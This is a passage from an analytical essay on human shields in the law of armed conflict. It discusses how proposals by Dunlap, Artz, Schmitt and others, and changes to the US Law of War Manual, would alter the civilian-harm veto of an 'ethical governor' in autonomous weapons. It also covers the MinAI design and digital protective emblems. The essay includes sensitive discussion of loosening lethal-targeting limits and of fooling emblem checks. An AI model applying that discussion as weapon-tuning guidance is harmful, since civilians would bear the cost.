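That premise is easiest to accept for people who chose to be there, such as the peace activists who travelled to Iraq in 2003 to shield sites from American and British attacks. An attacker does not have to count civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and Dunlap finds it hard to think of a more direct way to take part than trying to shield a real military target from a lawful attack.

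Haque reports that the ICRC takes a narrower view, under which volunteers take a direct part in hostilities only if they physically obstruct the attack. Activists who block a bridge against advancing troops might qualify, but activists on the roof of a power station would not, because they don't physically stop a bomb and protect the building only by making an attack unlawful or unpopular.

Dunlap's argument is hard to limit to voluntary shields. He considers it usually impossible to tell whether people in enemy territory are acting willingly, and he thinks the only legal question is whether their actions effectively defend the enemy's forces. In a late 2015 reply to Haque, he adds that armies may lawfully attack conscripts, however unwilling they are. But a conscript belongs to an armed force and can usually fight, whereas a villager chained to a gun has done no more than a bystander.

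According to Dorf, Amnon Rubinstein, a law professor and former Israeli education minister, and Yaniv Roznai, then a doctoral student, propose that voluntary shields should not count as civilians. As a safeguard, they would have an attacker who is in doubt presume that a shield is there under compulsion. Haque replies that decisive evidence is hardly ever available, so attackers who followed this presumption would in practice count every shield as a civilian. Artz is also sceptical, pointing out that Iraqi civilians received food when they gathered at palaces in Baghdad during the 1991 Gulf War, which makes it hard to say how voluntary their presence was. A discount for volunteers would therefore either apply very rarely or also be applied to some hostages.

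### Proportionate proportionality

Rubinstein and Roznai's main proposal also covers people forced to act as shields. In *Human shields in modern armed conflicts* (2011), they argue that using human shields benefits the defender whether or not the attacker fires, because many people will take any civilian deaths as proof that the attack was disproportionate, regardless of the legal standard.

*Human shields: Back to reality*, a newspaper article written around the time of NATO's bombing of Libya, argues that courts, governments and the media should pay much more attention to the crimes of those who use shields. It also proposes "proportionate proportionality", which would adjust the proportionality test when the enemy uses shields as a widespread or systematic policy, or when the shielded target is a clear and present danger to the attacker's troops or population.

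In Dorf's formula, a limit on civilian harm that would be X without shields becomes X + Y when the enemy forces people to act as shields. This fits systematic shielding, although Rubinstein and Roznai do not say how large Y should be. For guns and rocket launchers, they go further and treat any force sufficient to silence the enemy's fire as proportionate, unless the attacker could have silenced it while killing fewer civilians. Under this rule, the attacker must still choose the least harmful effective method, but there is no upper limit on civilian harm. If the only way to stop a single mortar were to destroy a full apartment block, the rule as they state it would allow the attack.

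They defend this as self-defence, arguing that an army that may not return fire cannot protect anyone. This argument is strongest when the launcher is about to be used to kill people and weaker when it threatens only an uncrewed aircraft. It hardly works at all when the target is a store of spare parts.

Dunlap reaches a similar result by counting an end to shielding as a military advantage in itself. He argues that where shielding has become a regular and effective method of warfare, a commander may accept more civilian deaths to stop it. Sporadic shielding would not justify this, and the shields themselves would never become targets. Dunlap acknowledges that the idea is related to reprisal, the doctrine that a normally unlawful act may be lawful as a response to an enemy's violations. The United Kingdom kept a right of that kind when it joined Additional Protocol I, but Artz notes that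 it may be used only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Dunlap, by contrast, would leave the judgement to the commander.

Haque objects that the law counts only concrete and direct advantages, and that speculation about deterring future shielding is neither. According to the JCFA study, the ICRC interprets "concrete and direct" as "substantial and relatively close". Striking one depot would probably do little to change an enemy's tactics across a whole war, and a commander could seldom show that it had. But Dunlap is right that legal interpretations can shift quickly. Most scholars had long rejected attacks on objects that merely help an enemy pay for a war, yet almost no government objected when the United States and its partners bombed the Islamic State's oil fields.

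### Artz's case for always pursuing the target

Artz considers all these adjustments half-measures. In her view, attackers should never let human shields keep them from a military target.

Artz starts from two existing approaches. Under what she calls the human rights model, the shields' right to life almost always outweighs the advantage of a single attack. Under the humanitarian model, the attacker also considers its duties to its own soldiers and citizens, and the side that used the shields is to blame for civilian deaths. She believes that concern for life motivates both models, the first for the people at the target now and the second for people whom an enemy might use as shields later.

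The problem, she argues, is that armies switch between the two. President George H. W. Bush warned Iraq before the 1991 war that shields would not deter American attacks, but American forces in Afghanistan tried to avoid civilian casualties even where the law would have allowed them. In the JCFA study's example, which involved more than shielding, American forces halted their first assault on Fallujah in April 2004 because so many civilians were dying, then attacked the city again in November.

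Artz then turns to behavioural psychology. People tend to repeat actions that have brought rewards. If the reward has come every time, they give up soon after it stops. A customer who puts a dollar into a Coca-Cola machine and gets nothing does not keep feeding it money. A slot machine pays out only now and then, which psychologists call intermittent reinforcement. A gambler on a losing run therefore can't tell whether the wins are over, and keeps playing.

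In her account, the shield user is the one gambling. Success is worth a great deal because it stops an army that a weak force could not otherwise stop. Failure does insurgents little harm because they do not answer to voters, may regard the dead as martyrs and can use the deaths as propaganda. Shielding can therefore persist even if it usually fails.

Artz argues that armies should not end the inconsistency by always holding fire, because shielding would then work every time and more forces, including governments, would adopt it. Her example is Bosnia in May 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces held 370 UN peacekeepers hostage and tied them to bridge supports to deter NATO air strikes. By June, the UN had withdrawn the troops who guarded isolated weapons-collection sites in the area.

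That leaves attacking the target every time. Artz expects this to make shielding worse at first. Shield users might bring more people, or choose children, much as someone whose lift button stops working presses it harder and more often before giving up. This reaction is known as an extinction burst. She accepts the resulting deaths because she expects the tactic to disappear afterwards.

She wants attackers to keep taking precautions. The aim is to "get the military objective being shielded every time", not to shoot the shields. Attackers would choose weapons that limit the harm, document the enemy's violations and, where possible, give warnings and try lesser measures before deadly force. But their method would still have to reach the target, because even one successful use of shields would encourage more.

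To fit this policy into existing law, Artz argues that the safety of everyone an enemy might later use as a shield is a military advantage that always outweighs the deaths in one attack. She relies on the Rome Statute, which refers to "clearly excessive" harm and to the "overall" military advantage, and on the declarations that several states made when they joined the Protocol. The Dutch declaration refers to the advantage from "the attack considered as a whole". That wording covers more than the effect of one bomb, but much less than ending a tactic in all wars. Also, if one advantage outweighs any number of deaths, the attacker no longer needs to weigh the two against each other.

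Artz's psychological argument also has a problem. A habit dies out only if it is no longer rewarded, and Artz says that the deaths of shields can bring a propaganda victory. An army that always fired would remove the protection shields give but could still hand the opponent that victory. In *The Defense Department's Indefensible Position on Killing Human Shields* (2015), Haque makes the same objection to the Pentagon's reasoning. He argues that if an attack ignores the shields, the fighters are no worse off than if they had used none, so any political benefit is a net gain. In the model above, Artz's policy works only if the cost of shielding, c, exceeds what the opponent gains from the deaths, nb.

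Dorf doubts that the policy would deter the use of shields. Even if the law allowed attackers to kill unlimited numbers of shields, many countries would still refrain for moral reasons or to avoid bad publicity, so the enemy would still have an incentive to use them. This objection is stronger than Dorf claims, because on Artz's account occasional restraint is what keeps the enemy using shields.

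Dunlap provides evidence for Dorf's premise but draws a different lesson from it. He attributes much of the recent success of shielding to the Obama administration's policy of attacking only with "near certainty" that no civilian would die, a far stricter standard than the law's. He also expects that in many or most cases commanders would hold back for policy reasons whatever the law allowed. Dunlap would relax such policies as well as the law. But the policies existed because political leaders wanted them, and those leaders would still have wanted them if the law had changed.

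Software with no limit on shield deaths would make a weapon respond as uniformly as Artz wants, but the government that owned the weapon could ground it or restore the limit after the first pictures of dead children. An enemy would have good reason to try to provoke that decision.

### The US Law of War Manual

For about eighteen months, the US Department of Defense's written guidance came close to Artz's position. In 2013, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wrote that forces could attack a target shielded by unwilling civilians only if the expected harm was not excessive. The department's first *Law of War Manual*, issued in June 2015, required feasible precautions but stated that harm to human shields did not prohibit attacks under the proportionality rule. It did not distinguish between voluntary shields and people forced to act as shields.

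Haque objected within days. If fighters entered an apartment building intending to use its residents as shields, he wrote, the residents would lose their protection from excessive harm through no fault of their own. He gave the example of a target that an attacker could strike from the north or the south. The northern strike would kill 10 passers-by, and the southern strike would kill 20 people whom the enemy had forced to stand there. If the target had little value, the manual could prohibit the northern strike as disproportionate but permit the southern one.

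The department had offered three reasons for its position, and Haque answered each:

- The side that uses shields assumes responsibility for their injury. Haque replied that this does not relieve the attacker of responsibility for the harm it inflicts.
- A rule under which shields could prohibit attacks would encourage their use. Haque rejected the idea of removing some people's protection to reduce the total harm, and he doubted that it would deter anyone.
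- Such a rule would let the defender's violations increase the attacker's obligations. According to Haque, the obligation stays the same, since it applies whenever civilians are near a target. He agreed that the enemy gains an unfair advantage, but killing the shields moves the unfairness onto them and not onto the enemy.

In late 2015, Dunlap replied that Haque had quoted no text explicitly taking the position Haque criticized, and that the manual required precautions. But Dunlap himself later said that in the manual's original version, harm to shields did not prohibit attacks under the proportionality rule. Precautions also do not replace proportionality, because an attacker can choose the most careful method available and still expect excessive deaths.

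The department removed the disputed statement in December 2016. Defence Online (2016) reported that the revised manual treats human shields as generally protected civilians, to whom the ban on excessive harm applies. The department kept the sentence that assigns responsibility to the side that uses shields, and it left some room to discount harm to them. The enemy's use of voluntary shields may be a factor in judging whether an attack is lawful, and a commander may determine that particular volunteers are taking a direct part in hostilities. A few weeks earlier, the department's general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, had predicted that the new text would not treat voluntary or involuntary shields as direct participants.

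Haque welcomed the change but thought the discount for volunteers still rested on the flawed argument about responsibility. Its defenders could cite the British manual, which allows the enemy's unlawful conduct to be considered in judging proportionality. Haque suggests that this passage may be addressed to courts reviewing a past attack rather than to commanders planning the next one. A court might reasonably acquit an officer in a borderline case without wanting other officers to plan borderline attacks.

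The third update, in July 2023, revised the section on assessing information before an attack and added one on verifying that targets are military objectives, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The announced changes did not include the provisions on shields, so the 2016 wording appears to remain in force. However, Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished mechanisms meant to limit civilian harm during operations.

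### What would change in the software

Suppose the ethical governor allows at most 10 civilian deaths in a strike on an arms depot. Twelve volunteers and 4 villagers who were forced to be there are standing on the roof, and a strike would kill all 16. The table applies the proposals to this case. The legal arguments come from the proposals, but their conversion into software is inferred throughout, and the numbers are invented.

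| Change to the veto | Legal argument behind it | Deaths counted | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shields count in full (Haque) | 16 | 10 | Blocked |
| Volunteers count half | Voluntary shielding is a factor (2016 manual) | 10 | 10 | Allowed |
| Volunteers do not count | They take part in hostilities (Rubinstein and Roznai) | 4 | 10 | Allowed |
| The same, but nobody can identify the volunteers | In doubt, presume compulsion (Rubinstein and Roznai) | 16 | 10 | Blocked |
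| Higher limit | Systematic shielding changes the test (Rubinstein and Roznai, Dunlap) | 16 | 20 | Allowed |
| No limit for shielded targets | Never let shields stop an attack (Artz) | 16 | None | Allowed |

Raising the limit may just lead the enemy to use more human shields, as Dorf's X + Y illustrates. An enemy who knows the limit is 10 needs 11 people to stop the attack, and if the limit rises to 20, the enemy needs 21. Some enemies could not find that many people or would not bother. Others would put the ten extra people on the roof, and the depot would still not be destroyed.

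Removing the limit would leave much of the governor in place. It would still search for the least harmful shot, as Artz's precautions require. It would also keep its absolute prohibition on attacking hospitals, since none of these arguments about shields directly addresses it. Rubinstein and Roznai's rule for firing weapons would, in effect, assign every shielded rocket launcher the governor's highest level of military necessity, at which no amount of collateral damage blocks an attack.

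All the looser rules need someone to decide whether the people at the target are shields or simply residents. Since that depends on the enemy commander's intent, a human would probably have to enter the decision, and would then control how much protection the civilians received. The political scientist Neve Gordon and the anthropologist Nicola Perugini have suggested that strong states already use the label "human shield" to legitimise civilian deaths. Dunlap answered that there was no evidence of such a norm and that American policy at the time was evidence against it. Even so, a software setting that loosened the veto whenever an operator applied the label would strengthen the temptation to apply it.

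Lowering the certainty requirement would instead address false triggers, such as fighters in civilian clothes. None of these authors proposes it as a response to disguise. The nearest legal dispute is over who should bear the burden of doubt. Before 2023, Lawfare notes, the US manual explicitly denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians. It now recognises that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024). *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) opposes the change and quotes an older objection that a presumption moves the burden of establishing how an object is used from the defender, who knows, to the attacker, who does not.

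The same reasoning could support a lower value of τ, the governor's certainty threshold. If planners reduced it from 0.9 to 0.7 and the software's certainties were accurate, about thirty of every hundred people it classified as combatants with certainty 0.7 would not be combatants. The 2023 text gives no number for τ, but it makes a low setting harder to defend. A lower τ would also make no difference when opponents use human shields, because the software already recognises them as civilians. The argument about responsibility is weaker here too. Fighters who dress as farmers endanger farmers, but if a drone kills a farmer whom no fighter had placed near a target, the attacker's choice of threshold is a large part of the reason.

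## The case for keeping the veto

The case for keeping the veto rests on the fact that a villager whom fighters force onto the roof of an arms depot has broken no rule and threatens nobody. Its supporters want courts to punish the fighters and the attacker to keep counting the villager as one civilian. Like the lawyers who favour loosening, they write mostly about commanders, so applying their arguments to software is again an inference.

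Few defenders of the veto think human shields should stop every attack. Bouchié de Belle reports that the jurist Eric David would have attackers hold fire whenever shields are present. She rejects this because it would reward the side that broke the law and give shields more protection than other civilians. She would apply the ordinary proportionality test, under which a target may be important enough to attack if five people are shielding it but not if five hundred are. For the ethical governor, this would mean keeping the table of acceptable collateral damage and counting every shield in full. The table might even have to be stricter, because under the ordinary test civilian deaths count no matter how important the target is.

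### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

According to Schmitt, Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I binds attackers even when defenders break the law, because the protections belong to individual civilians and neither army can forfeit them. Bouchié de Belle finds the same principle in the general law of treaties. A state may normally suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously breached, but Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for humanitarian provisions that protect people.

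Some experts would leave civilians forced to act as shields out of the proportionality judgement, so that the enemy gains nothing from its crime. Schmitt calls this view extreme and finds little precedent for it. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy misuses it, but a person hardly ever loses protection under the law because of what someone else did. The one possible exception is reprisal, which the Protocol severely restricts.

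Schmitt has more sympathy for a discount, under which compelled shields would count for less than other civilians, but he also considers it flawed. It makes up for the attacker's lost advantage but ignores the extra danger to the civilians, who are often those least able to resist. In 1999, NATO bombed a military camp at Korisa in Kosovo where Yugoslav forces had allegedly gathered civilians, and nearly 90 civilians died. NATO was fighting on behalf of the Kosovo Albanians, and Schmitt finds it illogical to value members of such a group less because their persecutors have forced them to act as shields. He also thinks a discount would complicate a judgement commanders already find hard. Software could easily apply the discount, but someone would still have to choose its size, which the law does not specify.

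Supporters of discounting shields' deaths can point to workers in a munitions factory, whose deaths many commentators would weigh less heavily while they are at work. Bouchié de Belle draws the opposite lesson, that the workers' location puts them at greater risk but does not reduce their legal protection. The comparison also fits compelled shields poorly, because hostages, unlike the workers, produce nothing for the enemy.

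The legal argument is weaker for states that never joined the Protocol, since experts dispute whether Article 51(8) has become customary law, as Schmitt concedes. By 2007, American targeting doctrine nevertheless applied the ordinary proportionality test to compelled shields.

Schmitt also proposes a compromise that would let an attack go ahead when the attacker cannot tell whether the expected harm to compelled shields would be excessive. If planners set a limit of 10 deaths and the software estimates between 7 and 14, his rule might permit the strike. Beth Van Schaack disagrees in *Human Shields: Complementary Duties under IHL* (2017). She argues that uncertainty does not reduce anyone's protection and that an attacker must suspend or cancel an attack that cannot meet the proportionality test. Schmitt admits that his rule would lower civilians' protection in practice. Casualty estimates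 usually come as ranges, so a machine that followed his rule might fire in many of the cases where the veto was supposed to matter.

### Schmitt and Bouchié de Belle on volunteers

Schmitt is much less protective of people who choose to be shields. He considers them direct participants in hostilities, so the attacker need not count their deaths. In his view, they may defend a target better than civilians who take up arms, because an attacker can always accept the risk of enemy fire but cannot lawfully strike if the expected civilian deaths are excessive. If volunteers' deaths counted as civilian deaths, a large enough crowd of volunteers would protect a target completely.

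Bouchié de Belle agrees that a large enough crowd can protect a target, but does not think this changes anyone's status. Like the ICRC, she asks whether the volunteers physically obstruct the attack, and she would judge each case on its facts. At one extreme, a Somali woman crossed a street with her arms raised to conceal one or two fighters, who fired from behind her gown.

One of Bouchié de Belle's arguments is weaker than it looks. She writes that if voluntary human shields lost their protection, their presence would be pointless and nobody would volunteer. Schmitt would presumably welcome that result. Her prediction may also be wrong, because Schmitt lists moral qualms and bad publicity alongside the law as reasons why attackers hold back, and changing the law would not remove the first two.

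She is more persuasive about the consequences of giving less weight to people who volunteer as human shields. If choosing to be near a target made a person count for less, the same would apply to a family that lived beside a barracks and ignored a warning to leave. Attackers would then have a reason to describe everyone near a target as a volunteer.

In practice, the two scholars disagree less than their theories suggest. Schmitt wants attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a civilian is not a willing shield, and he never treats children as volunteers. In the earlier example of an arms depot with 12 volunteers and 4 villagers on its roof, he would count 4 people and Bouchié de Belle would count 16. If nobody could tell the volunteers from the villagers, Schmitt would also count 16. They would still disagree about people whose willingness is public knowledge, such as those who answer an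 open call for volunteers.

### The Israeli Supreme Court on consent

In *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. IDF* (2005), Israel's Supreme Court considered whether an army can rely on a civilian's consent. The case concerned a procedure that let Israeli soldiers who came to arrest a suspect ask a Palestinian relative or neighbour to approach the house and warn the people inside. The army's written rules required consent, forbade force and threats, and barred the procedure if the commander thought the resident would be in danger. The army told the court that in hundreds of cases over two years it had forced no one to take part and no participant had been injured. The seven human rights groups that brought the case disputed that residents were free to refuse. They also cited Abu Muhsan, a Palestinian civilian who died in August 2002 while taking part in an earlier version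 of the procedure.

The court struck down the procedure. It held that an occupying army must not bring residents into a combat area, even with their consent, and that nobody can know in advance whether delivering the warning will be safe. Chief Justice Aharon Barak wrote that it is "practically difficult to estimate" when a civilian has consented freely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel's Use of "Human Shields" Barred*. The Independent quotes him as saying that "when an army unit comes at night, no one will refuse", and that the consent is not free 99 times out of 100.

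In December 2006, the same court took a position close to Schmitt's in its ruling on targeted killings. In the passage Schmitt quotes, Barak writes that people whom terrorists force to act as shields are victims, while those who do so "of their own free will, out of support for the terrorist organization", take a direct part in hostilities. The two rulings are compatible, but the first makes the second hard to apply. If soldiers talking to a resident on a doorstep cannot establish consent, an operator watching a roof through a drone's camera is much less likely to.

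### What attackers owe to compelled shields

The moral argument is similar to the legal one. Common justifications for killing enemy soldiers appeal to the threat they pose or the role they have taken on. A hostage on a roof poses no threat and has taken on no role. The commander who put the hostage there committed a crime, but that does not make the hostage's life worth less. Bouchié de Belle objects that giving human shields' lives less weight would make civilians "pay" for a belligerent's wrongs.

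In the most extreme cases, forces angered by fighters who hide among civilians attack the civilians themselves. Schmitt recalls that rebels in Zaire in 1997 complained of armed men firing at them from crowds of Rwandan refugees, and responded by attacking refugee camps, where they often slaughtered the occupants. No supporter of a looser veto defends such attacks. But Pablo Kalmanovitz, a scholar of the laws of war, explains in Humanity Journal's *Unsettling Effects of the Human Shield Concept* that each side finds it easy to blame the other, because shielding leads to harm only when one side puts civilians in danger and the other fires.

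In an Ethics & International Affairs post on the paradox of human shields, the political scientist Michael Gross argues that guerrillas are sometimes justified in using their own civilians as shields. The paradox is that willing shields take an active role in the conflict and become legitimate targets, which makes them useless as shields, while unwilling shields have not consented.

Gross tries to escape the paradox by comparing shielding to conscription. A state may force people to fight if the war is just, the burden is shared fairly across classes, the penalty for refusing is not extreme and the community as a whole has agreed to it. On this view, a guerrilla movement that met similar conditions could conscript human shields. It would have to use them sparingly, protect minors, and bring enough people to a target of low enough military value that the enemy would recognise an attack as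 disproportionate. It could not use shields to provoke a massacre that would sway world opinion.

If Gross is right, the side using these shields has done nothing wrong, so an attacker cannot cite its wrongdoing to justify discounting them. That supports keeping the veto. The comparison with conscripts also fits Dunlap's case for loosening the veto, but Gross's shields are useful only as long as the attacker regards them as civilians.

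Gross's conditions also depend on the attacker's restraint. A dependable veto makes shielding safer for the people used as shields and so easier to justify, which is awkward for anyone who supports the veto while condemning all shielding. However, few armed groups have the authority to conscript people fairly, and the law makes no exception for those that do. Gross adds that shielding compares well with conventional deterrence because it endangers a group's own people instead of threatening to kill the enemy's civilians, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks such threats are also wrong.

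### The accusation of shielding as an excuse

Another reason to keep the veto is that attackers can abuse the accusation of shielding. Gordon and Perugini (2017), in *Human Shields, Sovereign Power, and the Evisceration of the Civilian*, argue that states use the phrase "human shields" to justify civilian deaths in advance. They examined 1,221 articles that major publications printed between November 2015 and October 2016:

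| How the articles used the phrase | Articles | People described as shields |
|---|---|---|
| For volunteers | 65 | 7 |
| For people forced to act as shields | 272 | 9,456 |
| For people living amid the fighting | 731 | 3,354,800 |
| As a metaphor | 153 | n/a |

More than 99% of the people whom these articles called shields were simply close to the fighting. The total is probably too high, because Gordon and Perugini used the largest figure reported for each incident. It also measures how journalists used the phrase, which is a poor guide to how many people fighters used as shields. But it suggests the label has spread well beyond its legal meaning, which depends on a commander's intent.

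Gordon and Perugini also compare two battles for Mosul. In June 2014, thousands of Iraqi soldiers were defending the city against the Islamic State from positions among its residents, and Gordon and Perugini found no mention of human shields in the coverage they searched. In 2016, when Iraqi forces set out to retake the city, the United Nations warned that the Islamic State was using tens of thousands of people as shields. Gordon and Perugini attribute the difference to a bias in favour of states. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that the Islamic State was driving hundreds of civilians into the city to use as shields, whereas an army that defends a city from inside it may not be using anyone as a shield. Still, forcing hundreds of people into a city does not make everyone who lives there a shield.

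Labelling people "human shields" lowers their legal protection only if shields count for less than other civilians. Schmitt notes that if all shields count in full, an attacker does not need to establish who is one. This may be the best practical argument for keeping the veto as it is, because software that counts every civilian equally needs no "human shield" setting that an operator could misuse.

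Abdelghany Sayed (2024), in *What we talk about when we talk about 'human shields'*, argues that accusations of human shielding convince people because lawyers, like everyone else, already have a picture of it from photographs, films, cartoons and video games. In that picture, a lawless fighter hides behind civilians while a law-abiding army faces a dilemma. The phrase "human shields" brings to mind this picture and the emotions that go with it, which makes the audience readier to accept harm to civilians. Sayed traces the picture to colonial ideas about the peoples of the Global South.

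The accusation of using human shields has also spread beyond war. After a police raid in the Philippines killed the daughter of an alleged drug dealer, the government claimed that her father had used her as a shield. Sayed interprets images, and this method cannot show how often the images have influenced a decision to attack.

Sayed also describes how the accusation can affect prosecutions. During a preliminary examination of crimes in Afghanistan, the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court regularly mentioned the Taliban's alleged use of human shields. When the office asked to open a full investigation in 2017, it no longer listed shielding among the Taliban's crimes. Instead, it cited the allegation as a reason to think the international forces had not intended to harm civilians. In 2021, a new prosecutor gave the investigation of those forces lower priority, saying that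 anti-government groups had committed graver crimes. Sayed believes the allegation of shielding contributed to this outcome, but the prosecutor did not give it as the reason.

Van Schaack's main example is the last weeks of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, when as many as 40,000 civilians may have died. The government blamed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, for holding civilians hostage and using them as shields. Survivors said the government had directed them to no-fire zones and then bombarded the zones. A United Nations panel condemned the government for deliberately shelling the zones, as well as food queues and hospitals.

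Documents that appear to be legal opinions written for the government later leaked, although nobody has verified them. Van Schaack shows how they used the Tigers' violations to excuse the attacks:

- One assumed 40,000 civilian deaths, set them against more than 295,000 people "saved", and called the offensive a success. Van Schaack replies that the law weighs deaths against the advantage expected from a particular attack, and that winning the war is too remote to count.
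- Another described strikes on shielded targets as "positive punishment designed to end the unwanted behavior", which closely resembles Artz's argument about rewards and habits. Van Schaack objects that the people who suffer this punishment are the shields.
- The opinions also argued that because nobody could tell willing shields from unwilling ones, the government could ignore or discount them all. The presumption of civilian status requires the reverse.

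False accusations do not show that real shielding is rare. The same United Nations panel documented that the Tigers had created "human buffers", and Van Schaack calls their treatment of Tamil civilians despicable. In *Bodies Against War*, an essay from the same symposium as Van Schaack's, Banu Bargu argues that unequal wars give both sides an incentive to exploit shielding, and that attackers can use the allegation as an excuse even without evidence. A government can therefore lie about one attack and tell the truth about the next, which is a good reason to demand evidence for each accusation.

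### What the strict view costs

Keeping the veto means some lawful targets will escape, as the Islamic State convoy from Manbij did, and the fighters who survive may kill again. More of the attacker's own soldiers may also die. In April 2002, Israeli troops entered the Jenin refugee camp in the West Bank, where, according to Schmitt, militants used human shields extensively. Because of the risk to civilians, the army fought on the ground instead of bombing the camp. Twenty-three Israeli soldiers and about 55 Palestinians died. Nobody knows how many people air strikes would have killed, but the decision moved some of the risk from the camp's residents to the soldiers.

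Critics of restraint resent this transfer of risk. When Israel's Supreme Court banned the warning procedure in 2005, the lawmaker and former general Effie Eitam complained that the ruling "ties the hands of the army", as Fox News reported in *Israeli Court Bans Use of Human Shields*.

Van Schaack accepts that the law hampers attackers. The only alternative was to sacrifice the civilians, and the law's drafters rejected it. She argues that commanders already have to cope with bad weather and imperfect equipment, and should treat human shields as one more obstacle to overcome lawfully. But this comparison leaves out the enemy's incentives, since an enemy may use more shields once it learns that they work. Van Schaack would answer with prosecutions and diplomatic pressure, but these deter little if the chance of punishment is low.

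Defenders of restraint also argue that firing harms the attacker more than it seems to. Schmitt and Van Schaack warn that killing human shields can turn opinion against the attacker, and Van Schaack adds that soldiers have to live with what they have done. According to Kwai Pun (2026), in *Collateral Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that states which abandon humanitarian rules to win erode the legitimacy that sets them apart from their opponents. This argument will be more persuasive to a government fighting far from home than to one that expects to lose its own cities.

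How much the strict view hurts the attacker depends on what the shields protect. Under the proportionality test, the targets that escape should mostly be lesser ones, such as the depots, communication sites and mid-level headquarters that Gross mentions. The harm is greater when the shielded fighters are shooting at the attacker's troops, or when many lesser targets escape over a long war.

All these arguments concern people who are actually present. When the sign of protection is false, the reason for restraint is that an attacker might mistake a real ambulance for a fake one. That reason weakens as attackers get better at telling them apart.

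## The case for redesigning the veto

Some researchers would keep the veto's protections but make protected status harder to fake. An ambulance should still stop an attack under their proposals, but an ammunition truck with a red cross on its side should not.

### MinAI

The ethical governor judges an attack from start to finish. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) call it the most advanced prototype of "maximally-just" AI, meaning software that reasons about everything the law and the orders permit, including proportionality. They think such reasoning is prone to error and that a reliable version is a long way off. They argue instead for "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which contains only a short list of things a weapon must not hit.

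In this design, a person chooses the target and the weapon receives its target data from outside. As the weapon approaches, its seeker scans for protected symbols, protected locations, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons) and people who are out of the fight. If one of these unexpectedly appears in the area the weapon would affect, the weapon overrides the attack order and switches to a failsafe. MinAI does not propose attacks or weigh civilian deaths against military gain. Programmers fix its constraints in the code, which leaves the software little to interpret.

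Ordinary civilians are not on the list, so an opponent could not stop a MinAI weapon by putting twenty villagers on the roof of an arms depot. The commander who ordered the strike would have to judge whether the deaths were proportionate, and nothing in the weapon would protect people who arrived after that judgement. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent accidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. Their list would probably not prevent this one, because the train carries no emblem and nobody on board is surrendering.

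*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a very similar veto and shows a standard object detector picking out the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. So the basic task is feasible, but the detector would presumably detect a fake cross as readily as a real one.

### Three answers to a fake emblem

Galliott and Scholz expect some fighters to shelter behind a red cross or red crescent. They suggest checking marked sites with the Red Cross, watching for emblems that look out of place, and having the weapon respond only to unexpected protected objects.

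Checking with the Red Cross would work best for buildings, where planners may have days to ask, but it assumes that somebody holds a complete list. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), who both advise the ICRC, write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that no central body controls or distributes the physical emblem. Each side's competent authority decides when and where to display it, so the ICRC may not know about an army's genuine field hospital. A neutral organisation might also hesitate to tell an army that it does not recognise a site, because the army could then bomb it.

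Surveillance has a different weakness, because genuine emblems can also look suspicious. An aircraft watching a wide area might well notice a distinctive emblem like a red cross when it appears overnight on a warehouse, but real emblems also appear suddenly, especially where people have just been wounded. In the earlier example of a hundred marked vehicles, five of them fakes, if surveillance flagged four of the fakes and a tenth of the genuine vehicles, it would flag about fourteen vehicles in total. About ten of them would be real ambulances, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to fire, though it would justify another look.

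The design depends mostly on the rule about unexpected objects, which deals with fakes that planners have had time to study but does little about those that appear at the last minute. Suppose analysts see a truck with a red crescent being loaded with shells, conclude that the emblem is fake, and list the truck as expected. The weapon will then ignore the emblem. If the crew displays the crescent only after launch, the weapon aborts because nobody had listed it.

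It also creates a risk for real hospitals, because anything on the expected list loses the veto's protection. A planner who knows that a clinic stands beside the target, and accepts the risk to it, would presumably list the clinic. The weapon would then continue its attack even if a guidance error took it towards the clinic. Listing an object amounts to overriding the veto in advance, yet Galliott and Scholz describe only a log for later review, with nothing like the governor's two authorisations.

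Knowing about a hospital also doesn't guarantee its safety. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which was marked and whose GPS coordinates had been shared. American air strikes destroyed it in 2015, killing 42 people. If "expected" meant only that someone on the attacking side knew about the site, MinAI might have ignored that hospital too. In a safer version, each entry would cover a single object and include a reason, a responsible officer and an expiry time, and the veto would still apply to everything else nearby.

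Galliott and Scholz also consider an enemy who attacks or jams the seeker. They argue that the weapon doesn't need MinAI in that case, because humanitarian sites don't attack or jam seekers. This reasoning works for an isolated target, but in a town the jammer may belong to a unit two streets away from a hospital that has no part in the jamming.

### An emblem with a digital signature

The original red cross was designed to be easy to copy because, as D'Cunha and Vignati explain, armies had to be able to reproduce it quickly with whatever they had. An authenticated emblem is somewhat harder to produce, but it carries a digital signature that proves where it came from. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

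The ICRC has been developing an emblem of this kind for computer networks. It marks servers and online services, such as a hospital's patient records, so that military hackers will spare them. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out how the prototype, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), works:

1. The organisation that runs the servers signs a statement listing the network addresses it claims are protected, with a start date and an expiry date.
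2. An authority, such as a state or a non-governmental organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the organisation and that the organisation may issue emblems. The endorsement can restrict the emblem to certain addresses and cap how long it lasts.
3. The organisation ties its main key to its web address through certificates in public logs, so that it cannot later deny that the key was its own.
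4. An attacker's software fetches the emblem, checks the signatures and dates, and grades the result. The lowest grade is an unsigned emblem, and the highest is an emblem endorsed by an authority the attacker trusts.

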